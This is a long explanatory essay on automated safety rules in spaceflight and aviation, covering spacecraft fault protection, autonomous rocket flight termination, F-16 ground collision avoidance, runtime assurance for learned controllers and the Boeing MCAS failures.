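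I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby* reports that the recovery took three days and caused the mission to lose 30 observations. The mission team estimated that the loss, weighted by scientific importance, was far below 1%, and none of the highest-priority work was affected. According to SpaceNews, the team believed that the encounter state would have prevented a similar problem from triggering safe mode during the flyby.

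The cause was a timing flaw in the commands, which had scheduled two acceptable jobs at the same time. NASA found no fault in the hardware or the software. Testing the rules alone could not have prevented this, because they worked as designed. Someone would have had to check the new commands against everything else the computer was doing then. The episode is good evidence that the probe could survive an overload and regain contact, but weaker evidence about the encounter rules, which were not active.

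### An agent that made its own plans

NASA had tried a more ambitious approach on Deep Space 1, a technology-testing probe launched in 1998. For a few days in May 1999, a program named Remote Agent controlled the craft. Operators gave it goals, such as taking pictures of asteroids for navigation, and the program worked out the steps itself.

Remote Agent had a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program. The planner searched for a schedule that met the goals within its model's constraints on what the probe could do and when, including how long activities took and which could not overlap. The executive turned the schedule into commands. The diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware, inferred which part had probably failed, and looked for a way to work around the failure.

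Engineers choose the response to each fault beforehand in APL's system, whereas Remote Agent could combine facts about the hardware to find a response that nobody had written down. This should help with unexpected combinations of faults, but it makes the craft's behaviour harder to review before launch. Remote Agent's constraints were stronger than the penalty on steep ground in the rover example, because the planner had to reject any schedule that broke one. But they could not guarantee that the executive would carry out a good schedule.

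On 18 May, the day after the experiment began, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when its plan required. Two concurrent parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other.

The cause was a timing error. A program may check for a signal, find none, and go to sleep until one arrives. If the signal arrives between the check and the sleep, the program misses it and may never wake. Programmers can prevent this by combining the two steps into one that nothing can interrupt, but they had not done so in this part of the executive. The error had never appeared in thousands of runs on the ground because the signal had never arrived between the two steps.

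Two years earlier, in 1997, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had found an error of the same form. They built a simplified model of one part of the executive and used a model checker, SPIN, to explore the orders in which its programs could run. They found five timing and coordination errors, and the developers accepted that ordinary tests would not have caught them. The developers corrected that part, but the deadlock in flight came from a neighbouring part that the researchers had not modelled.

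After the failure, a separate team analysed the suspect code with the same kind of tool and found the flaw quickly. Controllers ran a shorter experiment on 21 May, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives. The probe was unharmed because its ordinary fault protection was still in place and controllers could switch the agent off.

The case for model checking is strong here because it found a kind of error that thousands of test runs had missed. But the engineers didn't apply the warning they had widely enough. When a tool finds a dangerous pattern in one part of a program, it makes sense to look for the same pattern everywhere else.

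### Keeping a heat shield towards the Sun

Parker Solar Probe has less room for error than New Horizons had. It repeatedly passes within about 6.4 million kilometres of the Sun's surface, and for much of that time it cannot contact Earth. A heat shield keeps most of the craft in shadow, but if the probe turns too far, direct sunlight falls on parts that cannot withstand it.

*Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) explains how engineers planned for failures on a space probe. They listed the ways each part might fail, asked whether each failure could expose the probe to the Sun, and planned how the probe would detect the failure and respond. This method normally considers one failure at a time, so it can miss two faults that are dangerous only in combination. The engineers partly made up for this by also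 working backwards from each bad outcome to its possible causes.

The design recognises nine critical faults. Seven concern power, temperature or the direction the craft points, including a warning that it is leaving the shield's shadow. The other two are repeated switching between processors and a long silence from Earth. Each of the nine leads to one of three safe modes.

For the power and heat faults, Parker switches off its instruments and enters a recovery mode. In the 2015 design, it leaves this mode when the fault has cleared or after ten minutes, and resumes science if its battery has enough charge. New Horizons would have waited for people to step in, but Parker has to resume science without them during a close pass. Its response to a long silence also depends on its distance from the Sun. Far away, silence suggests a broken radio link, so the probe enters a mode for finding Earth.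 If it comes within 0.25 astronomical units of the Sun while still in that mode, it returns to operations because observations are due.

Some of the protection works continuously, without waiting for a fault. As the probe gets hotter, it tilts its solar panels back behind the shield, an adjustment nobody on Earth could make in time. NASA's *In First for a Spacecraft, Parker Solar Probe Autonomously Manages Heat Load* describes the probe doing this in its first weeks in space. In Johns Hopkins APL's *From Ice to Fire*, an engineer says that changing the angle of one panel by a single degree would require 35% more cooling.

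Sensors near the edge of the shadow provide a further warning. They detect the edge of the Sun only when the probe begins to turn away from its ideal position, according to *Aiming Parker Solar Probe at the Sun with Simulink GNC Software*, a page from MathWorks, whose software the designers used. The arrangement has worked so far. Parker was out of contact when it made its closest approach up to then on 24 December 2024, and a signal two days later confirmed that it was in good health. It made more close passes in 2025.

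In the published designs of Parker Solar Probe and New Horizons, no learned system can command the spacecraft without a check. Engineers wrote the rules' conditions and responses. Claude planned routes for the Perseverance rover, but engineers checked them before they were sent to Mars.

A learned planner could in principle sit above a rule engine like Parker's and choose the observations. The existing rules would not be enough to make that safe, because they respond to sensor readings, and the sensors at the edge of the shadow would register a bad turn only after the probe had started to make it. A planner that can issue any command also needs a filter that predicts where each turn will end and blocks unsafe ones before the thrusters fire.

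## Rockets that decide when to destroy themselves

A space probe's rules mostly protect the probe, but a rocket also carries rules for destroying it before it can fall on people. If a rocket strays, its flight termination system ends the flight, usually by setting off explosive charges that tear open the propellant tanks. Some systems only shut down the engines.

For decades a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data and could send a destruct command by radio. The journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan describes two accidents that show how much depended on people. In 1998 a Titan IV lost control about 40 seconds after leaving Cape Canaveral, and the range destroyed it at 45 seconds. In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off at lift-off and crashed near a village. The rocket had a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, says China chose not to use it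 for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the pad. The Chinese government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds.

In autonomous flight termination, a unit on the rocket compares its position and speed with stored rules and fires the charges without asking anyone.

### Why launch sites gave up the button

Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide, while an onboard unit takes milliseconds. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* puts the time left to interpret the data and decide at 2.5 seconds, short enough that an officer under pressure could destroy a good rocket.

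An onboard unit also keeps working after the rocket drops below the horizon, where ground antennas cannot follow it. This made routes such as the one south from Cape Canaveral possible. Ground crews no longer need to set up the radio equipment for each rocket, which often took 72 hours. According to a briefing published by UNOOSA (2019), the UN's space office, autonomous units can also cover several vehicles at once, such as boosters flying back to land.

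A Falcon 9 made the first operational flight with such a system on 19 February 2017, from Florida. Wayne Monteith, the Air Force commander who approved it, recalled the launch as "very tense", because he would have been responsible for any failure. By 2023 SpaceX was launching once or twice a week. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel, thought that rate would be very difficult to reach without autonomous termination.

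Marzolf (2025) calls these systems standard equipment in space launches. According to Mobility Engineering, US federal launch sites were to require them from 2025. But the June 2025 edition of the American test ranges' shared rulebook, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), still has chapters on receivers for radio commands, and it also covers missile tests. Europe is further behind. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* (2024) describes a unit that the company Sener was still developing as a demonstrator.

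### One program and a new file for every launch

The main American system separates the program from the rules, as APL's probes do. NASA wrote the original program, the Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS), and the Air Force rewrote it to the standard for safety-critical software. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) describes two further parts, a "wrapper" that connects the core to a particular rocket's hardware and a Mission Data Load that contains the settings and rules for one launch. At the time, CASS was the only autonomous flight termination software the US Space Force had approved.

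Engineers can therefore certify the core once and reuse it, while the mission file changes with the route. James Simpson of NASA's Kennedy Space Center writes that the responsible range safety authorities configure the rules for each operation. For crewed flights, NASA adds its own requirements and certifies every flight.

Commercial launches also need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's guidance document *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) says an applicant must describe each limit and how the system will evaluate it. The FAA approves the operator's method of making rules as well as the rules themselves, so the operator can demonstrate the method on one representative mission and then apply it to later ones without submitting the results for every flight the licence covers.

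The rules therefore have levels. Federal regulations limit the danger to the public, an approved method turns those limits into flight rules, and the mission file holds the result. The top level includes conditions that no sensor can measure. The FAA points out, for example, that a rule to abort if the rocket "will pose a hazard" to a town requires knowledge of the future. Analysts have to convert such a rule beforehand into lines on a map and limits on speed or altitude. The unit will enforce a line even if they draw it in the wrong place.

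### Boundaries, gates and a clock

Most of these rules depend on the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would land if its thrust stopped now. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a rocket at height *h* with upward speed *u* would fall for

*t* = (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At a height of 30 kilometres and an upward speed of 700 metres a second, *t* is about 177 seconds. If the rocket is also moving forward at 1,000 metres a second, it would land about 177 kilometres ahead.

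Now suppose a steering fault accelerates the rocket sideways at 20 metres per second squared. After one second it has moved only ten metres off course, but it has gained 20 metres per second of sideways speed, which would carry it about 3.5 kilometres sideways during the fall. Each further second moves the impact point about that far again, so a rule based only on the rocket's present position would trigger much too late.

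Simpson groups the mission rules into four kinds, all of which NASA tried out in an aircraft test:

- A threshold rule applies when a measured value passes a limit. The unit can also use thresholds to detect when a stage ignites or burns out.
- A boundary rule applies when the rocket's position or impact point leaves a permitted corridor or enters a forbidden zone.
- A gate rule sets a line that the rocket may cross only if it meets certain conditions. Some gates move during the flight.
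- A green-time rule limits how long the rocket may fly without valid tracking data.

To apply a gate rule, the software draws a line from the impact point's previous location to its current one and checks whether the line crosses the gate, as Tech Briefs explains. Checking only whether the current location is on the gate would almost always miss the crossing, because an impact point moving at 3.5 kilometres a second travels 350 metres between checks made ten times a second.

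The green-time rule is the hardest to set because missing data can have several causes. A sensor may have failed on a healthy rocket, the fault that cut off the data may also have sent the rocket off course, or the rocket may already have broken up. The software therefore calculates the fastest that the impact point could move, given the rocket's last known state and its acceleration. It then divides the distance to the nearest limit by that speed to get the time available.

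NASA tested its rules on simulated failures that included a rocket flying straight up without turning, a tumbling rocket, a second stage that didn't ignite, and the loss of all data at lift-off.

### Four minutes of an invented flight

An imaginary rocket flies east over the sea, with an inhabited coast to the north. A boundary runs 60 kilometres north of the planned track of its impact point. Further on, the track crosses a populated peninsula. On a normal flight, 230 seconds after launch is the last moment when all the debris would still fall in the sea. The system needs two seconds to end the flight, so the analysts put a gate where the impact point should be at 228 seconds. (These timings come from an example in the FAA guidance.)

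- **0 seconds:** The rocket lifts off, and the unit begins checking its rules ten times a second.
- **100 seconds:** All valid tracking data stop. The impact point could move north at 3.5 kilometres a second and reach the boundary in 17 seconds. Allowing two seconds to end the flight, the unit starts a 15-second countdown.
- **104 seconds:** The data return and show the rocket on course. The countdown stops.
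- **160 seconds:** The second stage ignites, and a threshold rule detects the rise in acceleration.
- **190 seconds:** Acceleration falls 15% below the plan. The rocket is still on course and no rule applies yet.
- **236 seconds:** The impact point reaches the gate, eight seconds late. The mission file requires acceleration within 10% of the plan, so the unit fires the charges.
- **238 seconds:** The impact point has stopped moving, and the debris falls into the sea.

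The unit has destroyed a rocket that was on course, because the gate was the last place where it could do so safely. Past the gate, a weak engine could have caused the rocket to fall on the peninsula, and destroying it there would have dropped debris on the people below.

If the steering had failed at 100 seconds instead, the impact point would have crossed the northern boundary 17 seconds later. In the three to five seconds a safety officer needs to respond, it would have travelled another 11 to 18 kilometres, so the analysts would have had to move the boundary that much closer to the planned track to protect the same coast. UNOOSA lists wider limits among the advantages of autonomy because they give a rocket more room to stray from its track and recover.

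Operators normally switch the system off shortly before orbit, since an accidental explosion there would leave debris circling the Earth.

### Which mistake the voting favours

The briefing that UNOOSA published describes redundant processors that take data from redundant satellite-navigation and inertial sensors. Data from these sensors can conflict, and the FAA says the rules for handling inconsistent data should include a voting scheme.

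Suppose each unit has a small chance *p* of failing to fire when it should, and a small chance *q* of firing when it shouldn't. If the units fail independently, the choice of voting scheme has a large effect:

| Units that must vote to fire | Chance of failing to fire | Chance of firing wrongly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Either of two | *p*² | about 2*q* |
| Both of two | about 2*p* | *q*² |
| Any two of three | about 3*p*² | about 3*q*² |

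With *p* and *q* both at one in 1,000, letting either of two units fire cuts the chance of a missed destruct command to one in a million, but doubles the chance of destroying a good rocket to one in 500. Requiring two of three units to agree cuts the chance of each error to three in a million, but adds another unit. None of these schemes helps if the mission file is wrong, because every unit will read the same error and make the same decision.

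Designers generally prefer losing an uncrewed rocket to endangering the public. NASA explains that many unrecoverable errors in the termination system itself lead to destruction, because a unit that failed silently would leave people unprotected. When astronauts are aboard, a single fault must not be able to destroy the vehicle. The system may also have to delay the explosion until the crew's capsule has escaped, and designers have to consider whether the crew or controllers should be able to override the system.

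Reusing an uncrewed system for people is therefore risky even if it has an excellent record. NASA (2023) gives the example of the switch that arms the charges. The Space Force allows this switch to be in ground equipment and to stop being part of the system once ground crews have left the pad. That protects the ground crews but not the astronauts, who are still on the rocket.

### What American rules demand

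US launch regulations set safety requirements based on "conditional expected casualties", the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. If any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas the operator doesn't control, the FAA generally requires the operator to have a way to abort the flight. Above 0.01, the abort system must meet the strictest reliability standard. An operator can avoid the requirement if the rocket has a good enough record. Under the regulations, an autonomous system, a ground officer or a pilot can carry out the abort.

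Analysts may assume that a system meeting the strictest standard is 99.9% reliable, but they must still count the 0.1% chance that it fails. Suppose a steering failure would harm five people on average if the system failed to act, and 0.002 if it worked. The expected number of people harmed is then 0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 5, or about 0.007, which is within the 0.01 limit on the consequences of an abort. At 99% reliability, it would be about 0.052, more than five times the limit.

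Aborting a flight must never put the public at greater risk than letting the rocket continue, so a wrong course does not always justify destroying it. In January 2018 a European Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou, but its satellites still reached orbit. The FAA cites this flight as an example of a rocket that may be perfectly healthy despite a programming error. Under US rules, such a flight should continue if the risk along its actual path is acceptable.

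Human officers usually have a rule that lets them destroy a rocket that is "obviously erratic", which is useful against failures that nobody foresaw. An onboard unit cannot apply such a rule until somebody turns it into numbers, such as a maximum rate of rotation. The FAA nevertheless considers measurable rules far more reliable, and doesn't let operators count on an officer's judgment for failures they could have foreseen. This seems right for the common failures, but it makes the unit's effectiveness depend on how well analysts have listed what can go wrong.

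### Electron: a good rocket and bad data

Rocket Lab launched its first Electron from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, ground controllers lost contact with the rocket and a safety officer ended the flight. Nothing was wrong with the rocket. O'Callaghan reports that Rocket Lab later traced the lost telemetry to a programming error in ground equipment.

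This was a false activation, but the officer's decision was reasonable because a healthy rocket with a broken data link can look the same from the ground as one that is out of control. An autonomous unit would probably have let this Electron continue, because it reads onboard sensors and doesn't need the ground equipment that failed. The unit could still make the same mistake if its own sensors failed for longer than the green-time rule allowed. In January 2023 NASA tested its autonomous unit on another Electron.

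### Starship: the right command and weak charges

SpaceX's Starship failed in the opposite way on its first full test flight in April 2023. The rocket began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico, and its autonomous system issued a destruct command. SpaceX said all the detonators fired as expected, but the rocket kept tumbling in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up.

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the system "took way too long to rupture the tanks" and needed a much longer detonating cord. He thought the denser air lower down had probably helped destroy the rocket. The engineer Charlie Garcia studied the video frame by frame and saw gas venting just after three minutes, which may have come from holes made by the charges. When O'Callaghan wrote about the failure that autumn, there was no official public account of exactly what had gone wrong.

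Even so, according to SpaceX's own statement, the fault came after the decision. The rule was right and the unit sent the command, but the actuator was too weak for such a large rocket. Faster software or more voting units would not have helped. The system would have passed a test that ended when the unit sent its command, or even when the detonators fired.

The FAA guidance already had a better measure, which is the delay from the moment the rocket breaks a rule until the abort has taken full effect, for example when the impact point stops moving. In the invented flight, a 40-second delay with the engines still pushing the rocket sideways would let the impact point travel about 140 kilometres, far past the boundary and possibly onto the coast. Starship was over water, and its wreckage fell into the Gulf.

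The FAA required 63 corrective actions before the next flight, including a fix for the termination system, and SpaceX began fitting a new termination system in September 2023. The Range Commanders Council treats vehicle breakup and the reliability of the termination system and its software as separate analyses. Its 2025 edition also added telemetry data for autonomous systems. Another FAA circular, in the Federal Register (2025), gives guidance on single-use flight safety systems but does not cover their software.

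On 16 January 2025 SpaceX lost contact with another Starship a little over eight minutes after launch, before it had broken any destruct rule. The vehicle broke up about three minutes later. SpaceX concluded that the onboard destruct system had fired without a link to the ground, and that this time the vehicle had broken up as expected. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, and controllers diverted airliners. The FAA assumes in its guidance that some dangerous pieces will land after any abort, so even a system that works perfectly depends on someone having chosen a safe place for them to fall.

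## Fighter jets that take the controls to avoid the ground

Unlike a rocket's termination system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters is meant to save the aircraft and its pilot. It takes the controls for a few seconds, then hands them back. It guards against "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

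Earlier attempts to prevent these crashes relied on warnings. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why these didn't work well enough. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so it often sounds when the pilot already has the situation under control, and pilots learn to ignore it. A pilot who is overloaded, disoriented or unconscious will miss it. More training did not prevent the crashes either.

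In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, watching from another jet, called three times for him to recover. During the third call the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder himself.

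### From a map to the tail

The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly below and so cannot detect a mountain ahead. Since 1992 the system has instead combined a stored terrain map with the aircraft's position. Griffin and colleagues describe a cycle that the computer keeps repeating:

1. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead of the aircraft, bending the fan into any turn. In a steep dive it scans an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction.
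2. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each strip. This reduces the map to a simple profile of the ground ahead.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, with a roll to wings level and then a 5 g pull-up.
4. It lays this path over the profile. If they touch anywhere, it requests the recovery.
5. A part called the flight control coupler flies the manoeuvre, cancelling the pilot's inputs where necessary, and the system then returns control.

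The third step is the most important. The computer checks whether the recovery would still work, rather than where the aircraft will go if the pilot does nothing, because a pilot diving at a target is nearly always heading for the ground.

The second step is conservative. It treats a hill at the edge of a strip as if it were directly in the aircraft's path, so the system can pull up for a hill that the aircraft would have missed.

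The coupler can move the control surfaces, so it has to run on redundant, flight-certified hardware. Ordinary computers can handle the map and the prediction, but monitors inside the flight controls check that those computers are working properly before allowing a recovery.

Older F-16s posed an extra problem because their analogue flight control computers had no software to change. The engineers put a new digital processor into a spare slot in each of the computer's four redundant branches. The processors add their commands to the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals before they reach the circuits that keep the aircraft stable. Those circuits then respond to an automatic pull-up much as they would to a pull on the stick, so the engineers didn't have to redesign them.

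### Three requirements in order

The designers derived everything else from three requirements, with a fixed precedence:

1. **Do no harm:** the system must not cause an accident.
2. **Do not interfere:** it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. **Prevent collisions:** it must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

Avoiding the ground ranks last among the system's priorities, so the system has to stay inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or spoil the mission. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to open-source versions for civil aircraft, gives the example of an attitude sensor that the computer cannot verify. The computer switches the protection off, because it could pull the aircraft into the ground if it were wrong about which way is up. The safe default is therefore to leave the pilot flying, which is a good choice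 as long as the pilot is conscious. In a rocket's termination unit, by contrast, many unrecoverable errors lead to the rocket's destruction.

Meeting the second requirement also helps meet the third in the long run. The VAIL introduction points out that pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, after which it can't protect them.

This ranking largely sets the trigger time. Under the third requirement alone, the system would pull up early. The second delays the trigger until after a competent pilot would have acted. The latest possible trigger is the last moment at which the manoeuvre can still clear the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) turns this into a test with two parts. The recovery should use the strongest command the aircraft allows, and its lowest point should just touch the safety margin above the ground. If the command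 could have been stronger or the lowest point is above the margin, the system could have waited longer.

### An illustrative pull-up

The following numbers are a simplified illustration and do not come from the F-16's software. An aircraft dives at 45 degrees at 250 metres a second. It pulls up with 4 g of net turning acceleration, so its path is part of a circle:

- radius = *v*² / *a* = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 metres
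- height lost = radius × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 470 metres

The aircraft also loses 250 × sin 45° ≈ 177 metres of height every second in the dive. If it needs one second to roll upright before it can pull up, the recovery takes about 650 metres, over a third more than it would without the delay.

Speed matters even more because the radius depends on its square. At 300 metres a second, the pull-up alone takes about 670 metres.

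The net figure of 4 g is roughly what remains of a 5 g pull-up after subtracting gravity. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the turning rate for wings-level flight as (*g*/*v*)(*N* − cos *θ*), where *N* is the pull in g and *θ* is the angle of the flight path. At 45 degrees the aircraft has 4.3 g available for turning, and this falls to 4 g as it levels out. The height lost along that path adds up to about 450 metres, which is slightly less than the simple circle gives, so the circle errs on the safe side.

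Suppose the pilot in this dive is practising an attack with the wings already level and plans to start pulling up 620 metres above the ground. The automatic recovery needs 470 metres. A trigger anywhere between the two heights satisfies all three requirements, but the gap is only 150 metres, or less than a second of the dive. If cautious designers set the trigger at 820 metres, it would interrupt the pilot on every practice run, about a second before the planned pull-up.

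The gap can also vanish. A pilot who plans to pull 7 g, leaving about 6 g for turning, needs only 310 metres. A trigger at 470 metres would get in the pilot's way, and under the ranking, the system should not do that. But if the system waits and the pilot passes out at 400 metres, the system's 5 g pull-up comes too late. The order of the requirements leaves that risk with the pilot.

Designers cannot simply calculate when a recovery becomes a nuisance, because that depends on what pilots consider normal. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes using a recovery that pilots activate themselves to help develop the nuisance criteria.

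### Saves, nuisances and crashes

The Air Force began fitting the system in autumn 2014. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. According to the newspaper Maariv, Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that takes over its F-16s when they are at risk of crashing.

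Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy when the pilot was unconscious, and harder when the pilot was also pulling back on the stick. The F-22 has a different version of the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits that version with three saves, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. Lockheed Martin counts only the one in 2020.

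These tallies leave out false activations, so they don't show whether the system meets its second requirement. A dozen needless pull-ups would be well worth accepting for a dozen saves, but thousands would probably have led pilots to start switching the system off.

The VAIL introduction claims that the F-16 had no controlled flight into terrain in the first eight years after the system's installation. This is hard to reconcile with a fatal crash in Nevada in April 2018, when a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, lost consciousness under high g. The claim could still hold if restricted to aircraft on which the system was active and within its limits.

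The rule cannot prevent some kinds of crash. Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026) reports that another Thunderbirds F-16 crashed in California in December 2025 after blades in its engine broke. The pilot ejected about four minutes after losing thrust. Cohen's *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (2024) reports that an F-16 crashed there after partly losing power. A pull-up trades speed for height, so it cannot keep an aircraft in the air for long if the engine has failed.

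### A backup for any controller

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning, and that the complex "black box" it supervises is the human pilot. Engineers can verify the system's roll and pull-up even though they cannot verify the pilot's future decisions. The same arrangement could supervise a neural network flying in place of the pilot.

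The Simplex architecture is the classic form, with a primary controller, a backup controller and a monitor. The primary controller operates the machine in normal conditions and may be too complicated to verify. The backup controller is simple and verified, and may do nothing except get the machine to safety. The monitor sends the primary controller's commands to the actuators until a switching condition is met, then sends the backup's commands instead.

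Most of the difficulty is in deciding when to switch to the backup. The monitor has to check whether the backup could still keep the machine within its limits if it took over now, because waiting until the machine breaks a limit is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall at 100 miles an hour and two feet away from it. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

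A spacecraft approaching another in a straight line can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, where *a* is its braking in metres per second squared and *d* is its distance from the other craft in metres. With braking of 0.1 metres per second squared, a craft 20 metres away may approach at no more than two metres a second. If the monitor checks only once a second, it has to switch at about 22 metres, because the craft covers two metres between checks.

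A fighter has too many possible speeds, angles and heights for engineers to work out every safe state beforehand. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state, as Auto GCAS does. The simulation must end in a state the machine can safely maintain, such as being parked for a car or circling over open ground for an aircraft. Longer simulations are less accurate because small errors grow over time.

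Designers also have to decide when the backup returns control to the primary controller. A "latched" design keeps the backup in control until the machine meets a release condition, while an "unlatched" one returns control as soon as the machine is safe again. An unlatched design is less intrusive, but if the primary controller keeps steering toward the same hill, control may switch back and forth between the two.

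Runtime assurance is attractive for learned controllers mainly because engineers can retrain the primary controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. But the safety guarantee depends on the model used to predict the aircraft's motion. If the real aircraft is heavier than modeled, or its engine weaker, the switch to the backup can come too late. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against treating runtime assurance as a substitute for confidence in the primary controller. If the backup has to take over every minute, the aircraft may stay safe but won't complete its mission.

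Even the simple backup can be hard to obtain. One existing controller for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft was a lookup table that took up hundreds of gigabytes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) proposes a way to use an unverified backup. The backup must supply a complete sequence of commands, and the monitor accepts it only if a simulation shows that it leads to permanent safety. The machine can always fall back on the last accepted sequence. In tests with simulated F-16s, the researchers paired a faulty primary controller with a faulty backup and still aimed to avoid every collision. With this design, the monitor and its model of the aircraft must be proven correct instead of the backup.

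### Learned controllers on a real F-16

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can control. In September 2024 Singletary and colleagues used it to test Guardrails, a form of runtime assurance that blends commands where Simplex switches between them. The aircraft received

(1 − *λ*) × the pilot's command + *λ* × the backup's command,

where *λ* is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary on the map without changing its height. Between the extremes, the pilot kept part of the control and felt no sudden jerk.

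The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, including a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700. Guardrails completed all 14 tests in five flights. In the g-limit test, the aircraft exceeded the permitted 4 g by a fraction of a g because the controls lag slightly behind the command. The tests are good evidence that the filter works against a determined human pilot. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers, which may fail in ways a test pilot wouldn't think of, and about low flight, since the floor was roughly three miles above the desert.

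Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft separately. The X-62A fought the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI in 2023. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team took a neural network from training to live flight in six months, while earlier projects had taken years. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes more than 100 test points with agents trained to evade missiles. Engineers could correct an agent and send the update to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says it was unclear whether the tests followed a repeated cycle of flying and retraining or a single sequence.

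In April 2026, an AI agent intercepted a live target 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The agent used an infrared sensor to follow the target, a T-38 training jet, as The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports. A parallel programme tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that their users set. The Air Force statement in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* doesn't include how many times the rules were triggered or what the agent was trying to do when they were. That information would be more useful for judging the safety rules than the number of successful intercepts.

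Runtime assurance can also protect a controller while it learns. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a spacecraft learning to fly near another would sometimes hit it. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated spacecraft to fly around another and inspect it, while a filter enforced limits on position, speed, attitude, temperature and power all at once. They also ran the learner and the filter at different rates to find a good balance between performance and safety. These limits can conflict, for instance if the craft has to turn its solar panels away from the Sun to avoid a collision, so a filter with many rules needs the same consistency check as any other rule set.

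### MCAS: a rule that kept firing

Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also moved an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Its false activations led to two crashes of the 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when it is already high. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

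The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor it used read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots raised it again with the electric trim switches on their control columns. Using the switches reset the rule, but five seconds later its condition was still true, so MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

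Each MCAS activation could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, so two in a row without a correction could bring it close to its limit. Parker Solar Probe's rule for restarting a detector counts its attempts and stops after one, but MCAS did not count its activations.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches, but these also disconnected the electric trim. The Ethiopian crew used them, but then could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air at high speed. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so before the first crash most pilots didn't know it existed.

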